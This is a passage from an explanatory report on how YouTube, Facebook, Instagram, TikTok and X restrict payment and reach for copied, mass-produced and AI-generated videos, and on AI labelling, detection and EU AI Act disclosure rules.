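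**Animals in peril.** YouTube won't pay channels that rely heavily on emotionally manipulative themes, and gives the example of repetitive scenes of animals in exaggerated distress or peril. According to Halprin, that includes videos in which someone then rescues the animal. The rule on generic content also covers characters who repeatedly go through the same situation with the same outcome.

But many good cartoons put an animal in danger, and YouTube allows a series about recurring characters if each episode has its own story. Mark Lawrence I Garilao's kitten clips, including the one with the pool of slime, might or might not meet that standard. A reviewer would have to watch several to decide whether they tell different stories or repeat one predicament.

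**The AI doctor.** YouTube won't pay channels that feature an AI "doctor" offering diagnoses, health advice or wellness remedies, and it makes no exception for correct advice. It is less clear how many videos it takes to lose payment. YouTube writes that "channels uploading this content" can't earn money, which taken literally would include a channel with one such video. But The Desk's *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos* (2026) reports that YouTube may remove channels with excessive amounts of it.

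YouTube also doesn't explain what happens to a real doctor who presents videos through an AI double. It is also unclear whether the policy covers the synthetic news anchors in the war-news network that DFRLab studied. YouTube's definition begins with AI personas that "deliver information on sensitive topics", which would include a newsreader discussing politics. But it then describes experts who give advice, and newsreaders don't give advice. In the interview, Halprin mentioned finance, law and health but not politics.

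### Misleading titles, spam and children's videos

A misleading title or thumbnail may break YouTube's Community Guidelines, in which case YouTube can remove the video as well as refuse to pay for it. In January 2025, YouTube announced stronger enforcement against titles and thumbnails that show or describe something the video doesn't include, especially in videos about breaking news, current events or politics. YouTube started in India and planned to add more countries over the following months.

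Pak Gov Update's fake picture of a crying Jay-Z would be an obvious candidate for removal. It might also disqualify the channel from payment, because reviewers check thumbnails and the off-putting category includes deceptive imagery. YouTube gives the example of a realistic picture that tricks viewers into believing a celebrity has died or a natural disaster has happened.

Since February 2025, YouTube has also removed videos that realistically simulate dead people describing their own deaths. An AI true-crime channel could break this rule even if its viewers know that the victim isn't really speaking.

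YouTube's Community Guidelines also cover spam. When YouTube renamed its policy in 2025, it described mass-produced videos as something users "often consider spam", and it later cited spam when it terminated the fake-trailer channels and 20 channels in the "ghost creators" network. But YouTube doesn't treat all repetitive channels as spam. According to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid*, the three categories affect a channel's revenue, not whether its videos stay online. In both known cases, YouTube also had evidence of deception or coordination, so they don't show how much repetition alone would lead it to treat an unpaid channel as spam.

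Videos that creators mark as "made for kids" must meet additional quality principles. YouTube won't reward videos that are heavily promotional, encourage bad behaviour or use familiar children's characters in strange or risky situations. It also objects to videos that falsely claim to be educational, such as one whose title promises to teach colours but which teaches them incorrectly. The principle most relevant to AI slop covers videos that are hard to follow because of jumbled stories or unclear sound, which YouTube says often result from mass production or automatic generation.

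A single video that breaks these principles may earn little or nothing from advertising. YouTube may suspend a channel from the Partner Program if it focuses heavily on low-quality children's videos. The YouTube Kids app has been stricter since July 2022, when YouTube began removing low-quality videos that use deception, sensationalism or manipulation to attract children. The same video may stay on the main service without earning advertising revenue.

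### Inactive channels

YouTube can also stop paying a channel because nobody is using it. At present, it may do so after six months without an upload or a post. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Updates Partner Program Terms & Shorts Payout Rules* (2026) describes the test that will apply from 1 February 2027, when the entry thresholds rise. A channel will count as active if it meets any one of these conditions:

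- 1,000 watch hours in the past year
- 1 million Shorts views in the past 90 days
- two long videos or five Shorts uploaded every 90 days

A channel that meets none of the requirements will have another 90 days to reach one of the two audience figures. An active farm could upload five Shorts in a morning, so the test will mainly affect dormant channels, including any that operators keep in reserve or hope to sell. Members must also accept new terms by 31 January or stop earning from the affected features until they do, so anyone who owns dozens of neglected channels will have to log in to each one.

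### What a channel can lose

The main penalty for reused or inauthentic content is suspension from the Partner Program, which ends the channel's access to advertising, subscription revenue and YouTube's other payment features. YouTube can suspend any or all of a creator's accounts, temporarily or permanently. Suspended creators can appeal, and can generally reapply after 90 days. For a problem with a single video, such as material that advertisers would avoid, YouTube can limit or stop advertising on that video alone.

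YouTube can also withhold money that a channel has already earned. It may delay payment for up to 90 days while it investigates, deduct earnings linked to a violation from the unpaid balance or from future payments, and refund advertisers. These measures are least effective against long-running farms. Suppose a farm earns $6,000 a month for a year before YouTube suspends it, with the last month still unpaid. YouTube can withhold that $6,000, but the operator has already received $66,000, and a suspended channel has no future earnings to deduct from. Early detection would reduce the farm's profit much more than a strict penalty at the end of the year.

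Termination removes the whole channel, and YouTube's monetisation policies reserve it for "exceptional circumstances". People who have lost payment on one channel may not use another, new or existing, to get around the restriction, and YouTube may also terminate all their channels if they do. According to its log of policy changes, people whose channels it has terminated can also lose their current accounts, and YouTube will reclaim any outstanding revenue. To enforce this, YouTube has to know that the same person runs both channels.

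### AI-generated music

On 4 December 2026, YouTube announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026) that it was "currently rolling out" a change that excludes fully AI-generated music from subscription payments. The next day, *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music* (Kotzer, 2026) still described the change as a plan, based on an earlier report in Variety.

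The tracks are only partly demonetised. They lose their share of subscription revenue from YouTube Music and YouTube Premium but can still earn advertising revenue, and musicians who use AI to help write or produce a song remain eligible for both. Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's business with record companies, told Axios that YouTube would rather set limits than remove a whole category of music (Flynn, 2026, *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*). The streaming service Tidal has gone further, with a ban on fully AI-generated music from 9 December.

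The subscription money comes from a shared pool, so every payment for an AI track leaves less for everyone else. If AI tracks received 2% of the pool, excluding them would raise the other payments by about 2%. The actual share is unknown. Diab told the Financial Times that a "huge influx" of low-effort music was taking money from human artists, but said the financial effect on them was not yet significant. He declined to say how much AI music YouTube had. Music executives had lobbied YouTube for months to make the change, according to *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’* (Constantin, 2026).

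On YouTube, an AI-generated cartoon can earn both advertising and subscription revenue if it is original and varied enough, but a fully AI-generated song earns no subscription revenue, however good it is. YouTube therefore has to determine how each track was made, using its own detection technology, creators' disclosures and digital watermarks. It hasn't said how much human work a track needs to avoid the exclusion, so someone who writes the lyrics and generates everything else can't tell from the announcement whether the song will qualify.

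## What rules do Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X apply?

If YouTube refuses to pay a channel, its operator can post the same videos on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X. These platforms have rules on copying similar to YouTube's, but most have no close equivalent of its rule against mass-produced videos. A copier loses money, viewers or both, depending on the platform.

### Facebook

In March 2025, Facebook announced its Facebook Content Monetization programme. *Facebook ramps up TikTok battle by letting creators monetize their Stories* (Morris, 2025) reported that the programme would pay creators simply for sharing photos and videos on the site. In July 2025, Facebook explained how people who share other creators' work could lose that income.

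Facebook's *Combating Unoriginal Content to Protect and Elevate Creators* (2025) announced penalties for accounts that repeatedly and improperly reuse other people's videos, photos or text posts. These accounts can't use Facebook's payment programmes for an unspecified period, and Facebook shows all their posts, including any original work, to fewer people. When its systems detect duplicate videos, Facebook demotes the copies, whoever posted them. It was also testing links from copies to the originals.

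In the same announcement, Facebook said that in the first half of 2025 it had acted against about 500,000 accounts for spammy behaviour or fake engagement and taken down about 10 million profiles that impersonated large content producers. These numbers come from a wider campaign against spam that began in April, according to Plagiarism Today's *Facebook to Fight Unoriginal Content* (2025). They predate the July penalties and mostly concern other offences, since a reuploader who posts under their own name isn't impersonating anyone.

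Meta said it removed more than 20 million impersonating accounts in 2025, or about 55,000 a day. Meta's *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (2026) adds that reports of large creators being impersonated fell by 33%. Meta didn't say how many accounts it had demoted or stopped paying for unoriginal content. It reported that views and watch time for original Reels, its short videos, both roughly doubled between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025. But it gave no figure for unoriginal Reels, so we can't tell whether original ones gained a larger share or people watched more Reels of every kind.

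Meta published a more detailed definition of originality in March 2026. Anything an account's owner filmed or produced counts as original. A Reel that uses other people's footage can also count if it focuses on the creator's "on-screen presence" and the creator presents something new, such as fresh information or analysis. It doesn't count if the creator only watches along, pulls faces, joins clips together, narrates what viewers can already see, adds borders or captions, or changes the speed. An account that keeps posting mainly unoriginal material may lose recommendations and payment, though its owner can appeal.

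The new wording is stricter about narration. In July 2025, Facebook listed voiceover as one way to make borrowed material one's own, provided that it meaningfully enhanced the material. Now an operator who puts an AI voice over someone else's clip has to add information that the clip doesn't contain. The requirement to be on screen could also exclude faceless creators. A film critic who talks over short extracts without appearing can earn money on YouTube, but the same video is unoriginal on a strict reading of Meta's definition. Meta doesn't explain whether a voice alone counts as a presence.

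AI-generated videos fit the definition more easily. Tubefilter's *In the midst of Slopageddon, Facebook says it wants to promote original* (2026) points out that the definition contains nothing specific to AI and that the word "produced" leaves some room for generated material. A farm that generates 300 versions of one kitten story has copied no one's footage, so it appears to meet the definition. The "Mila Vasari" clips are harder to classify because the account's operator produced a new performer, but the music and movements came from real guitarists. A reviewer would probably see the clips as original work unless they knew the guitarists' performances, in which case they could call the clips duplicates with edits.

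Creators can also look for copies with Meta's content protection tool, which finds matches to their Reels across Meta's platforms. In March 2026, Meta was testing a version that also detects possible impersonators. In November, Meta said it was exploring ways to limit the reach of repeat reposters. Facebook had already announced a penalty of that kind sixteen months earlier, so either Meta was considering a stronger one or the existing penalty had left much of the problem unsolved.

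### Instagram

Instagram's main penalty for reposting is to stop recommending the account. It introduced this penalty for Reels in 2024. On 30 April 2026, it extended the penalty to photos and carousels, which are posts with several pictures (Instagram, 2026). Followers still see the account's posts, so a page with millions of followers keeps much of its audience, but a new page that depends on recommendations will struggle to grow.

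Instagram applies the test to the account as a whole. According to Social Media Today, it treats an account as an aggregator if most of its posts over a rolling 30-day period are reposts. Suppose an account has posted 60 reposts and 40 original items in the past 30 days. It could become eligible again if its owner deleted 21 reposts, leaving 39, or added 21 original items, making 61.

Instagram offers deletion as a remedy, whereas YouTube forbids it as preparation for a review. Adding original posts may be even easier for a farm, because Instagram's definition of original work includes anything the user "personally created" and doesn't mention AI. If Instagram accepts generated pictures, an operator could make the 21 extra posts in an afternoon and keep reposting.

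Edited material counts as original if the edits add information, context or a point of view that isn't obvious from the source. Text that only describes what is happening doesn't count, and neither does a watermark, a border or a credit in the caption. Instagram exempts publishers it has identified as having licences or explicit permission from creators. A paid clipper who has permission from one streamer may not be among them. Instagram advises people in that position to use its tools, such as joint posts or the paid partnership label.

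By Instagram's own count, 75% of its recommendations in the United States came from original posts by April 2026. The other quarter did not, although Instagram had begun to exclude aggregators of Reels two years earlier. Social Media Today suggests that excluding aggregators may also have a downside for Instagram, because they help trends spread and make the app more entertaining.

### TikTok

TikTok used to pay popular creators from a $2 billion Creator Fund, but the fund largely failed to pay them meaningful amounts. In 2023, TikTok decided to close it in the United States, Britain, France and Germany (Sternlicht, 2023). TikTok was already testing a scheme for longer videos, which it made permanent in March 2024 as the Creator Rewards Program (TikTok, *Introducing the New Creator Rewards Program*, 2024).

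Members of TikTok's creator rewards program must be at least 18 and have a personal account in good standing, 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days. Only videos longer than one minute earn money. IBTimes UK's *TikTok Creators' Rewards Programme Faces Drastic Pay Reductions* gave the same requirements in 2026, and Li and Banks found the view threshold unchanged in August. TikTok requires ten times as many followers as YouTube but far fewer views. An account with 100,000 views a month would have 300,000 in 90 days, while a YouTube channel that qualifies through Shorts needs 10 million in the same period.

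TikTok calculates payment from four main measures: originality, play duration, search value and audience engagement. Originality means high-quality work that is unique to the creator and shows their point of view or creative thinking. Play duration combines the time people spend watching with the share who finish the video, and TikTok says the formula favours accounts with clear, engaging videos over those with "an excessive amount of videos". Videos on subjects that many people look up score higher on search value. TikTok also considers how long an account's audience watches advertisements. It hasn't published how it weights these measures, so outsiders can't calculate how much less a copied or repetitive video would earn.

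Storrito, a company that sells a scheduling tool for Instagram, writes that a video must also get at least 1,000 views on the For You feed, TikTok's main stream of recommendations. It says Duets and Stitches, which incorporate another user's video, don't qualify, and neither do fully AI-generated videos, even when the creator labels them. TikTok's 2024 announcement doesn't mention an exclusion for AI-generated videos, and Li and Banks argue that the programme makes viral AI videos financially attractive. Storrito may be describing a later rule, but a vendor's blog is weak evidence for a rule that would exclude so many farms.

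**Copies in the feed.** TikTok also restricts copies posted by people who aren't in the programme. Its April 2024 Community Guidelines (TikTok, 2024) excluded unoriginal or reproduced material without "any new or creative changes" from the For You feed. The current wording may differ, because TikTok has since revised the guidelines, and toolongdidntread's *Community Guidelines* (2026), a page that tracks changes to them, recorded that another version would take effect on 24 September 2026.

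TikTok removes videos that infringe copyright. It said in a filing with California's attorney general that it bans accounts that repeatedly break its rules. It is less clear whether someone who reposts with permission could lose an account, because the 2024 guidelines only made unoriginal videos ineligible for the feed.

In 2026, TikTok was also testing systems to find accounts dedicated to AI spam about politics, financial advice and medicine, according to Uppbeat's *TikTok cracks down on AI spam so real creators can stand out*. This is closer to YouTube's approach because it concerns an account's overall activity, but those subjects would not cover a farm that makes cartoon animals.

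The one-minute minimum gave farms a reason to make longer videos. A copied joke or goal often lasts only a few seconds, so an operator who wants to be paid has to add something. The promoters' formula of stolen celebrity clips beside Minecraft footage suits this rule, because a longer interview extract easily fills a minute and the game gives viewers something else to look at while the celebrity talks. AI narration is another cheap way to fill the time.

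Longer videos also cost slightly more to make. The imaginary farm that spends $2 on each video gets about 48 seconds from a packaged AI service, which is too short to earn anything from Creator Rewards. At the same price per minute, a 61-second video costs about $2.50, so 300 of them cost roughly $760 a month instead of $600. If three of them got a million paid views each, at 10 cents to $1 per 1,000 views, the farm would end the month between a $460 loss and a $2,240 profit. Much longer videos would cost more, and a smaller share of viewers might finish them, so a farm that makes generic clips has good reason to keep them just over a minute.

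### X

X has changed its payment rules more than the other platforms, largely because people were copying posts to earn money. Its old scheme, Creator Revenue Sharing, paid people based on the conversation their posts generated. According to Akdogan (2026), in *X Original Content Rewards*, a sharp reply to a famous account could earn more than a thoughtful post on the writer's own profile. This encouraged people to post whatever would provoke a response, including other people's videos.

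X first tried to fix the scheme by cutting payments to aggregators. In April 2026, it cut them to 60% and planned to cut another 20% in the next payment cycle, according to EMARKETER's *X cuts aggregator payouts to curb spam and reward original creators*. This would have left aggregators with 40% or 48% of their original pay, depending on how X calculated the second cut. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said the company would never infringe on speech or reach but wouldn't pay for manipulation.

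In May, Bier announced that X had found large accounts using software to repost material from smaller ones without credit. According to PetaPixel's *X is Cracking Down on Accounts That Rip Off the Work* (2026), X began identifying these posts and assigning all their impressions, the number of times they appeared on people's screens, to the original creator. Because impressions affected pay, creators could now earn money from copies of their work.

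Despite these changes, X closed the scheme to new members on 7 August and stopped counting earnings a month later. Pavithran's *New rules revealed* quotes Allegra Jacchia, X's head of creators, as saying the incentives had become "misaligned" because some people reused others' work for money. The replacement, Original Content Rewards, started on 8 September.

X's *Original Content Rewards Program* sets these entry conditions, among others:

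- a paid X Premium subscription
- 500 verified followers
- 500,000 impressions from verified users in the past 90 days, counted in the main Home feed and excluding replies

In August, Pavithran gave the last threshold as 5 million impressions, but X's page now lists 500,000. Members earn only when Premium subscribers see their posts in the Home feed, and each subscriber counts once per post. A farm with a huge audience but no Premium subscribers in it would therefore earn nothing from X.

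X won't pay for copies, compilations that add little, or posts with only slight changes, such as a filter, a different speed or added text. It also excludes videos reposted from another platform by someone other than the author. Commentary counts as original if it adds a real perspective. People who break the rules can lose a post's earnings or their place in the programme, temporarily or permanently, and they can appeal.

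X also refuses to pay for anything "created or posted using automated means". That could exclude nearly every content farm, but X doesn't define the phrase, which could also cover a post that a human wrote and scheduled. It probably doesn't cover all AI video, because X has a separate penalty for posting AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI, which would be unnecessary if AI videos could never earn money. Since March 2026, X has suspended people who do this from payment for 90 days, and permanently if they do it again.

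Before that rule, an account could qualify for payment while spreading fake war footage. 404 Media described one account whose video of missiles landing near the Dome of the Rock in Jerusalem was shared thousands of times. The account remained eligible for payment even though other users had attached a correction, known as a Community Note. X now excludes from payment any post with a Community Note that users have rated helpful. It also excludes posts that are exclusively about how to make money on X, so its rules also affect people who teach content farming.

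In November, X began offering selected users cash bonuses as another incentive to post video, according to *X launches new bonus program for video creators* (Hutchinson, 2026).

### The platforms side by side

Search Engine Journal's *Meta Follows YouTube In Crackdown On Unoriginal Content* (2025) notes that neither Meta nor YouTube banned AI-generated material outright in the measures they announced in July 2025. The table summarises the rules on copying and mass production, with TikTok's test for copies in its 2024 wording. YouTube's entry thresholds will rise in February 2027.

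| Platform | Entry threshold for payment | Test for copied material | Test for mass-produced material | Unit judged | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 1,000 subscribers, plus 4,000 watch hours in a year or 10 million Shorts views in 90 days | Meaningful difference from the original | Videos must vary and have creative, educational or other value | Whole channel | Loss of payment |
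| Facebook | None given in its originality rules | Something genuinely new, with the creator on screen | None in its originality rules | Single copies and whole accounts | Less reach; repeat copiers also lose payment |
| Instagram | None given in its originality rules | New information, context or point of view | None in its originality rules | Account's posts over 30 days | No recommendations |
| TikTok | 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in 30 days | New or creative changes | Pay formula doesn't favour "excessive" numbers of videos | Mostly single videos | No place in the For You feed |
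| X | 500 verified followers and 500,000 impressions from verified users in 90 days | Meaningful transformation of the original | No posts made by "automated means" | Single posts and whole accounts | No pay for the post, or removal from the programme |

### Taking away money or viewers

Withholding pay affects only people the platform would otherwise have paid, and many copiers earn their money elsewhere. Suppose a clipper receives $1 per 1,000 views from a client and 10 cents from the platform. Losing the platform's payment cuts that income by about 9%, while a demotion that halves the clipper's views cuts it by half. Demotion also hurts people who post product links, build up accounts to sell or haven't yet reached the threshold for payment.

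Demotion also protects the original creator's audience, which a payment rule may not do. If X refuses to pay for a copied video but continues to recommend it, people may watch the copy and never see the original. X says it won't restrict reach, which leaves this problem largely unsolved. But a payment rule lets people share a video for fun without losing viewers, and it removes the motive for people who copy mainly to earn money from the platform.

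On Facebook, crediting the source with a link can send some of a copy's viewers to the original, whether or not either account earns money, but only if people click it. X's reallocation of impressions required no action from viewers, but it affected only payments, and only creators enrolled in revenue sharing could benefit. X doesn't mention reallocation in the rules for its new programme.

These measures do little about a farm that makes its own repetitive videos, because there is no earlier upload to credit and no copy to demote. YouTube can refuse to pay such a farm under its rule on generic content. Facebook and Instagram would need to treat it as spam or change their definitions of originality.

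### When videos move between platforms

A platform has to be able to identify the original before it can demote a copy or credit its source. If a reuploader posts a new TikTok video on Facebook before its creator does, Facebook may have nothing to compare it with. If other people then repost the video and Facebook relies on upload dates, it could treat the first reuploader as the source and demote everyone else's posts, including the creator's if they post it later. Meta's content protection tool doesn't solve this because it starts from Reels that the creator has already posted on Facebook.

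Facebook advises creators not to post videos with other apps' watermarks. A visible TikTok watermark would reveal a reupload, but a copier can crop it out or find a version without one. X's rule against reposts from other platforms applies even if the original isn't on X, but X still has to find out who made the video, because a creator who posts their own work on several platforms looks much like a copier.

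Payment rules have a different weakness, because each platform can stop only its own payments. If YouTube suspends an operator, they can still earn from the same videos on TikTok or Facebook if their accounts there qualify. New accounts may need time to reach the thresholds, so operators who already run accounts on several platforms have an advantage. They also pay only once to make each video. If a $20 video earns $15 on each of three platforms, the operator makes a $25 profit, or $10 if one platform stops paying.

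## Do AI labels limit these videos?

Besides withholding money or viewers, platforms label AI-generated videos. A label shows only that someone used AI to make a video, not whether they took it from another creator, published 300 others like it or deserve a share of the advertising revenue. YouTube's help page *Disclosing use of GenAI content* states that disclosing AI use won't limit a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money. An original documentary with AI-generated pictures can therefore be labeled and still earn money under YouTube's payment rules, while a copied holiday video needs no label but earns nothing.

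### What creators have to disclose

YouTube requires creators to disclose when they use AI to generate or meaningfully alter realistic material. One example in YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* is a fictional tornado moving towards a real town. The rule exempted scripts, ideas and captions produced with AI, as well as beauty filters and clearly unrealistic content such as animation. A content farm that mass-produces scripts or cartoons with AI may therefore have nothing to disclose.

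TikTok also requires a label on realistic AI content, including images and audio, according to *TikTok AI disclosure policy* (Rodrigue, 2026). The platform bans some AI videos even if they are labelled, such as fake reports that seem to come from a reputable news organisation.

Hiding AI use can be riskier than disclosing it. Somantix Ledger quotes a YouTube warning that creators who repeatedly fail to disclose may have videos removed or lose their place in the Partner Program.

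### How a video gets its label

The simplest way to label AI videos is to ask the uploader. On YouTube, uploaders select "Yes" or "No" under "AI use" when they post a video. This fails when people lie, forget or misunderstand the rule. None of the 26 channels in the war-news network described by DFRLab acknowledged using AI.

Software can also attach a signed record to a file showing how it was made. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for these records, called Content Credentials, and a platform can read them when someone uploads a video. The signature makes a record hard to forge, but the record is lost if someone captures the video with a screen recorder or uses an editor that doesn't preserve it, so a missing record doesn't show whether AI was used.

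A hidden watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the picture or sound. Google's SynthID, for example, makes slight changes that people can't notice but Google's detector can recognise. Heavy editing can still damage a watermark, and many generators don't add one. A platform also needs the right detector to read it. In November 2025, TikTok announced a watermark that only it can read (*More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content*, 2025). It planned to add the watermark to videos made with its own AI tools and to uploads that arrive with Content Credentials.

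If an operator uploads a generated clip to TikTok with its credentials intact, TikTok reads them, labels the clip and adds its own watermark. If someone downloads the clip, edits it and posts it on TikTok again, the credentials may be gone, but TikTok may still find the watermark. If they post the edited clip on YouTube instead, YouTube can't read TikTok's watermark and has to rely on other evidence.

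The public has a similar problem. A year later, TikTok launched a web page where anyone can check an image or video for its watermark (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls*). The page only recognises material made with TikTok's own AI features, so a negative result doesn't mean a video is free of AI.

A platform can also use a classifier, which is software trained to recognise AI-generated material from its appearance or sound. It needs no cooperation from the uploader or the company that made the generator, but it misses some AI videos and wrongly flags some human-made ones. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of AI videos and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 20% of a million uploads are AI-made, it labels 160,000 of them correctly and 8,000 human-made videos wrongly, so about 5% of its labels are wrong. If only 2% are AI-made, it labels 16,000 correctly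 and 9,800 wrongly, so about 38% of its labels are wrong. As generators improve, a classifier trained on last year's videos may also miss more of this year's.

YouTube began using automatic detection in 2026 to label videos whose makers had not disclosed AI use. Creators who think YouTube has made a mistake can change the disclosure themselves, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos*. They can't remove a label if they made the video with YouTube's own AI tools or if its C2PA record shows it is fully AI-generated. This distinction is sensible because a record from the generator is much stronger evidence than a classifier's prediction. But a dishonest operator can still remove a correct label from a video that has no such record, at least until someone at YouTube reviews it.

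YouTube may place its AI label on the video player if the material is photorealistic. For animation and other unrealistic material, the label may appear only in the expanded description, where many viewers will never see it.

### The AI Forensics study

AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms' algorithms, checked how often AI videos on TikTok carry a label. In a second report on AI slop, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) followed "agentic AI accounts", their term for accounts that use AI tools to publish in bulk and test what attracts viewers.

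To find the accounts, the researchers opened a new TikTok account in Italy and watched a few dozen AI posts from accounts they already knew. They then scrolled through the For You feed for two hours on each of three days in July and August 2025. They watched AI posts to the end and skipped everything else within five seconds, which led TikTok to recommend more AI posts. They exported the viewing history and removed accounts that didn't post AI material, which left 383. They monitored 354 of these daily from 13 August to 13 September.

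Together, the 354 accounts had more than 4.5 billion views. The busiest account posted 374 times in a month, but the 205 accounts that added posts averaged only about one a day. The researchers treat such regular posting as a sign of automation, though a person could easily post once a day by hand.

They then counted the labels:

| Label | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13,934 | 55.4% |
| Official label added by the creator | 7,630 | 30.3% |
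| AI mentioned only in the description or hashtags | 2,946 | 11.7% |
| Official label added by TikTok | 347 | 1.4% |
| None, with an internal mark apparently meaning "not AI" | 293 | 1.2% |

These counts total 25,150 posts, but the accounts had published 43,798. The difference may be because the counts include only accounts whose posts were all AI-generated.

The researchers estimate from these counts that TikTok itself labels less than 1.38% of AI content. That figure slightly understates TikTok's detection, because TikTok had little reason to label posts that creators had already labelled. Of the 14,574 AI posts whose creators had not disclosed AI use, TikTok labelled only 347, or 2.4%.

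Stanusch and colleagues' counts don't support their estimate that TikTok's AI detection is 95% accurate. If they are right about the internal mark, TikTok's system classified 640 posts, 347 of them (54%) correctly.

Only 38 creators labelled all their posts, while 112 never used a label and 229 labelled some posts but not others. This last group evidently knew about labels, so ignorance of the rule can't explain every missing label. Some of the unlabelled posts may not have needed a label, because TikTok's rule covers only realistic material and the accounts also posted cartoons.

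The sample doesn't represent all of TikTok. It came from one personalised feed, which kept recommending more of whatever the researchers had just watched, including many sexualised images of women. The researchers also identified AI by eye, so they may have missed the most convincing accounts. But their earlier study, which used TikTok's search results, found that a similar share of AI content, about 50%, had no label.

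By 13 November 2025, 68 of the 383 accounts were no longer accessible. The researchers couldn't tell how many TikTok had removed and how many the owners had deleted or renamed. One of the 68, "realscarytok", had published 1,333 videos with 85 million views, including fake reports with ABC News branding. The researchers assume TikTok deleted it, but only after it had been active for months.

TikTok's payment rules excluded far more of these videos than its labels could have. Of the 354 accounts, 129 had enough followers for the Creator Rewards Program, and 89 of those also had enough views. Only 13% of all the videos qualified for payment, largely because most lasted five to eight seconds and the minimum is one minute. One account reached the minimum by joining two versions of the same 35-second story, probably made by running the same prompt twice.

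### Billions of labels

By contrast, TikTok said in November 2025 that it had helped to label more than 1.3 billion videos. By July 2026 the total had passed 3 billion, according to C2PA.

TikTok's total in the billions and AI Forensics' 1.38% can both be correct because they measure different things. TikTok's total is cumulative and combines creators' own labels with those based on credentials, watermarks and detection. AI Forensics measured the share that TikTok had labelled by itself within one group of accounts. TikTok's total also comes without a count of all AI videos, so it doesn't show how many had no label.

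In the AI Forensics sample, 31.7% of posts had an official label from either the creator or TikTok. If all of TikTok resembled that sample, the 1.3 billion labels would imply about 4.1 billion AI videos, including 2.8 billion without an official label. TikTok itself would have added about 57 million of the labels. The true numbers are probably quite different, partly because TikTok can automatically label anything made with its own tools.

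People have used those tools to publish more than 5 billion videos, according to Libertad Digital's *TikTok lanza una herramienta abierta para detectar contenidos creados con inteligencia artificial* (2026). This figure counts videos made with TikTok's AI filters and generators, not labels, and dates from four months after the 3 billion figure. It shows that TikTok supplies a lot of the AI material it has to label.

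### Seeing less AI

Labels could limit a farm's audience if viewers used them to avoid AI videos. In November 2025, TikTok announced a test of a setting that lets people choose to see more or less AI-generated content in their For You feed. TikTok said the setting was meant to adjust the amount of AI content, not remove it entirely.

The setting can only affect videos that TikTok has recognised as AI. If 59 of the 100 videos in a feed are AI-made, as in Kapwing's test, and TikTok recognises 45% of those, removing every one it recognises would still leave 32 AI-made videos among the remaining 73, or 44%. TikTok may do better than this if it also acts on suspicions that aren't strong enough to justify a public label. Stanusch and colleagues doubt that the setting will work well and argue that people should be able to block AI content completely.

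Letting viewers ask for less AI also gives operators a new reason not to label their videos. If labeled videos reach fewer of those viewers, an honest operator loses part of the audience to a dishonest one.

### Do labels change what people watch, share or believe?

YouTube says disclosure won't limit a video's audience, but that assurance covers only how YouTube itself treats the video. If viewers skip labelled videos, the recommendation system may show those videos to fewer people. But a label can also start an argument in the comments, which counts as engagement and could bring in more viewers.

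Stanusch and colleagues found no relevant correlation between labels and views. That is weak evidence that labels have no effect, because creators mostly decided which videos to label. Suppose a label reduces views by 10%, but creators who use labels make videos that would otherwise get about 10% more views than other creators' videos. Both groups would then get nearly the same number of views, which would hide the label's effect. Some creators seem to think labels matter, since they removed the AI hashtags from a post for a day and then put them back.

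The comments provide some evidence about trust. The researchers searched up to 50 comments per post for terms such as "AI" and "is this real". Among posts with comments, 16.5% had at least one that mentioned AI or questioned whether the video was real. These comments were more common on political videos and imitation news than on animation, and more common on posts creators had labelled than on unlabelled ones. Viewers may have noticed the label, or creators may have been more willing to label videos that were obviously AI-made.

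An experiment could separate these explanations by showing the same video to everyone, but with a label for a randomly chosen half. Researchers could then compare how long people watched, whether they shared the video and whether they believed it. The label could affect some of these more than others. Someone who learns that a news report is AI-generated may stop believing it, while someone watching a cartoon kitten learns nothing new from the label and has little reason to stop watching. TikTok appears to have tested the wording of its labels, with some users seeing "Creator labeled as AI-generated" and others "Contains AI-generated media". That could show which wording works better, but not how viewers behave without a label.

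### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union now legally requires some disclosure. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies both to companies that supply AI generators and to people who use them to make deepfakes. A deepfake is synthetic or altered material that resembles real people, places or events and could pass as authentic.

| Who | What they must do | From |
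|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of new generators | Mark the output so that software can recognise it | 2 August 2026 |
| Suppliers of generators already on the market before that date | The same | 2 December 2026 |
| People and companies that make deepfakes | Disclose that the material is artificial | 2 August 2026 |

The later date comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that changed the AI Act's timetable. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Usercentrics, a company that sells privacy software. The Omnibus postponed most of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI until December 2027 or later, but the law firm Ropes & Gray says it left the transparency duties largely unchanged. Existing generators received only four extra months.

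Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Before fining an anonymous channel, an authority would have to find out who runs it, which may be difficult if the operator is outside the EU. Material in circulation before 2 August doesn't need to be marked retroactively, although the European Commission recommends doing so where feasible, as the law firm Cobalt explains.

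Article 50 covers only some of what farms publish. The maker of a realistic image like Pak Gov Update's picture of Jay-Z crying would now have to disclose that it is AI-generated. For a cartoon kitten, the company that supplies the generator has to mark the file, but the operator doesn't have to tell viewers. Neither duty applies to a plain reupload.

Neither duty requires a platform to demote AI videos or stop paying for them. YouTube and TikTok do have to mark the output of the generators they supply. If other suppliers comply too, platforms should receive more videos with marks they can read, unless operators remove the marks before uploading.

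## How does a platform detect networks whose videos are all different?

An operator with ten channels can generate a new kitten story for each of them every day. In every story, a kitten gets stuck and cries for help, and its father pulls it out, but the kittens, houses and voices are different each time. No two videos share a frame or a sentence, so fingerprint matching finds no copies. Someone who watched all ten channels would soon notice the repeated plot, but software can fill new channels faster than people can check them.

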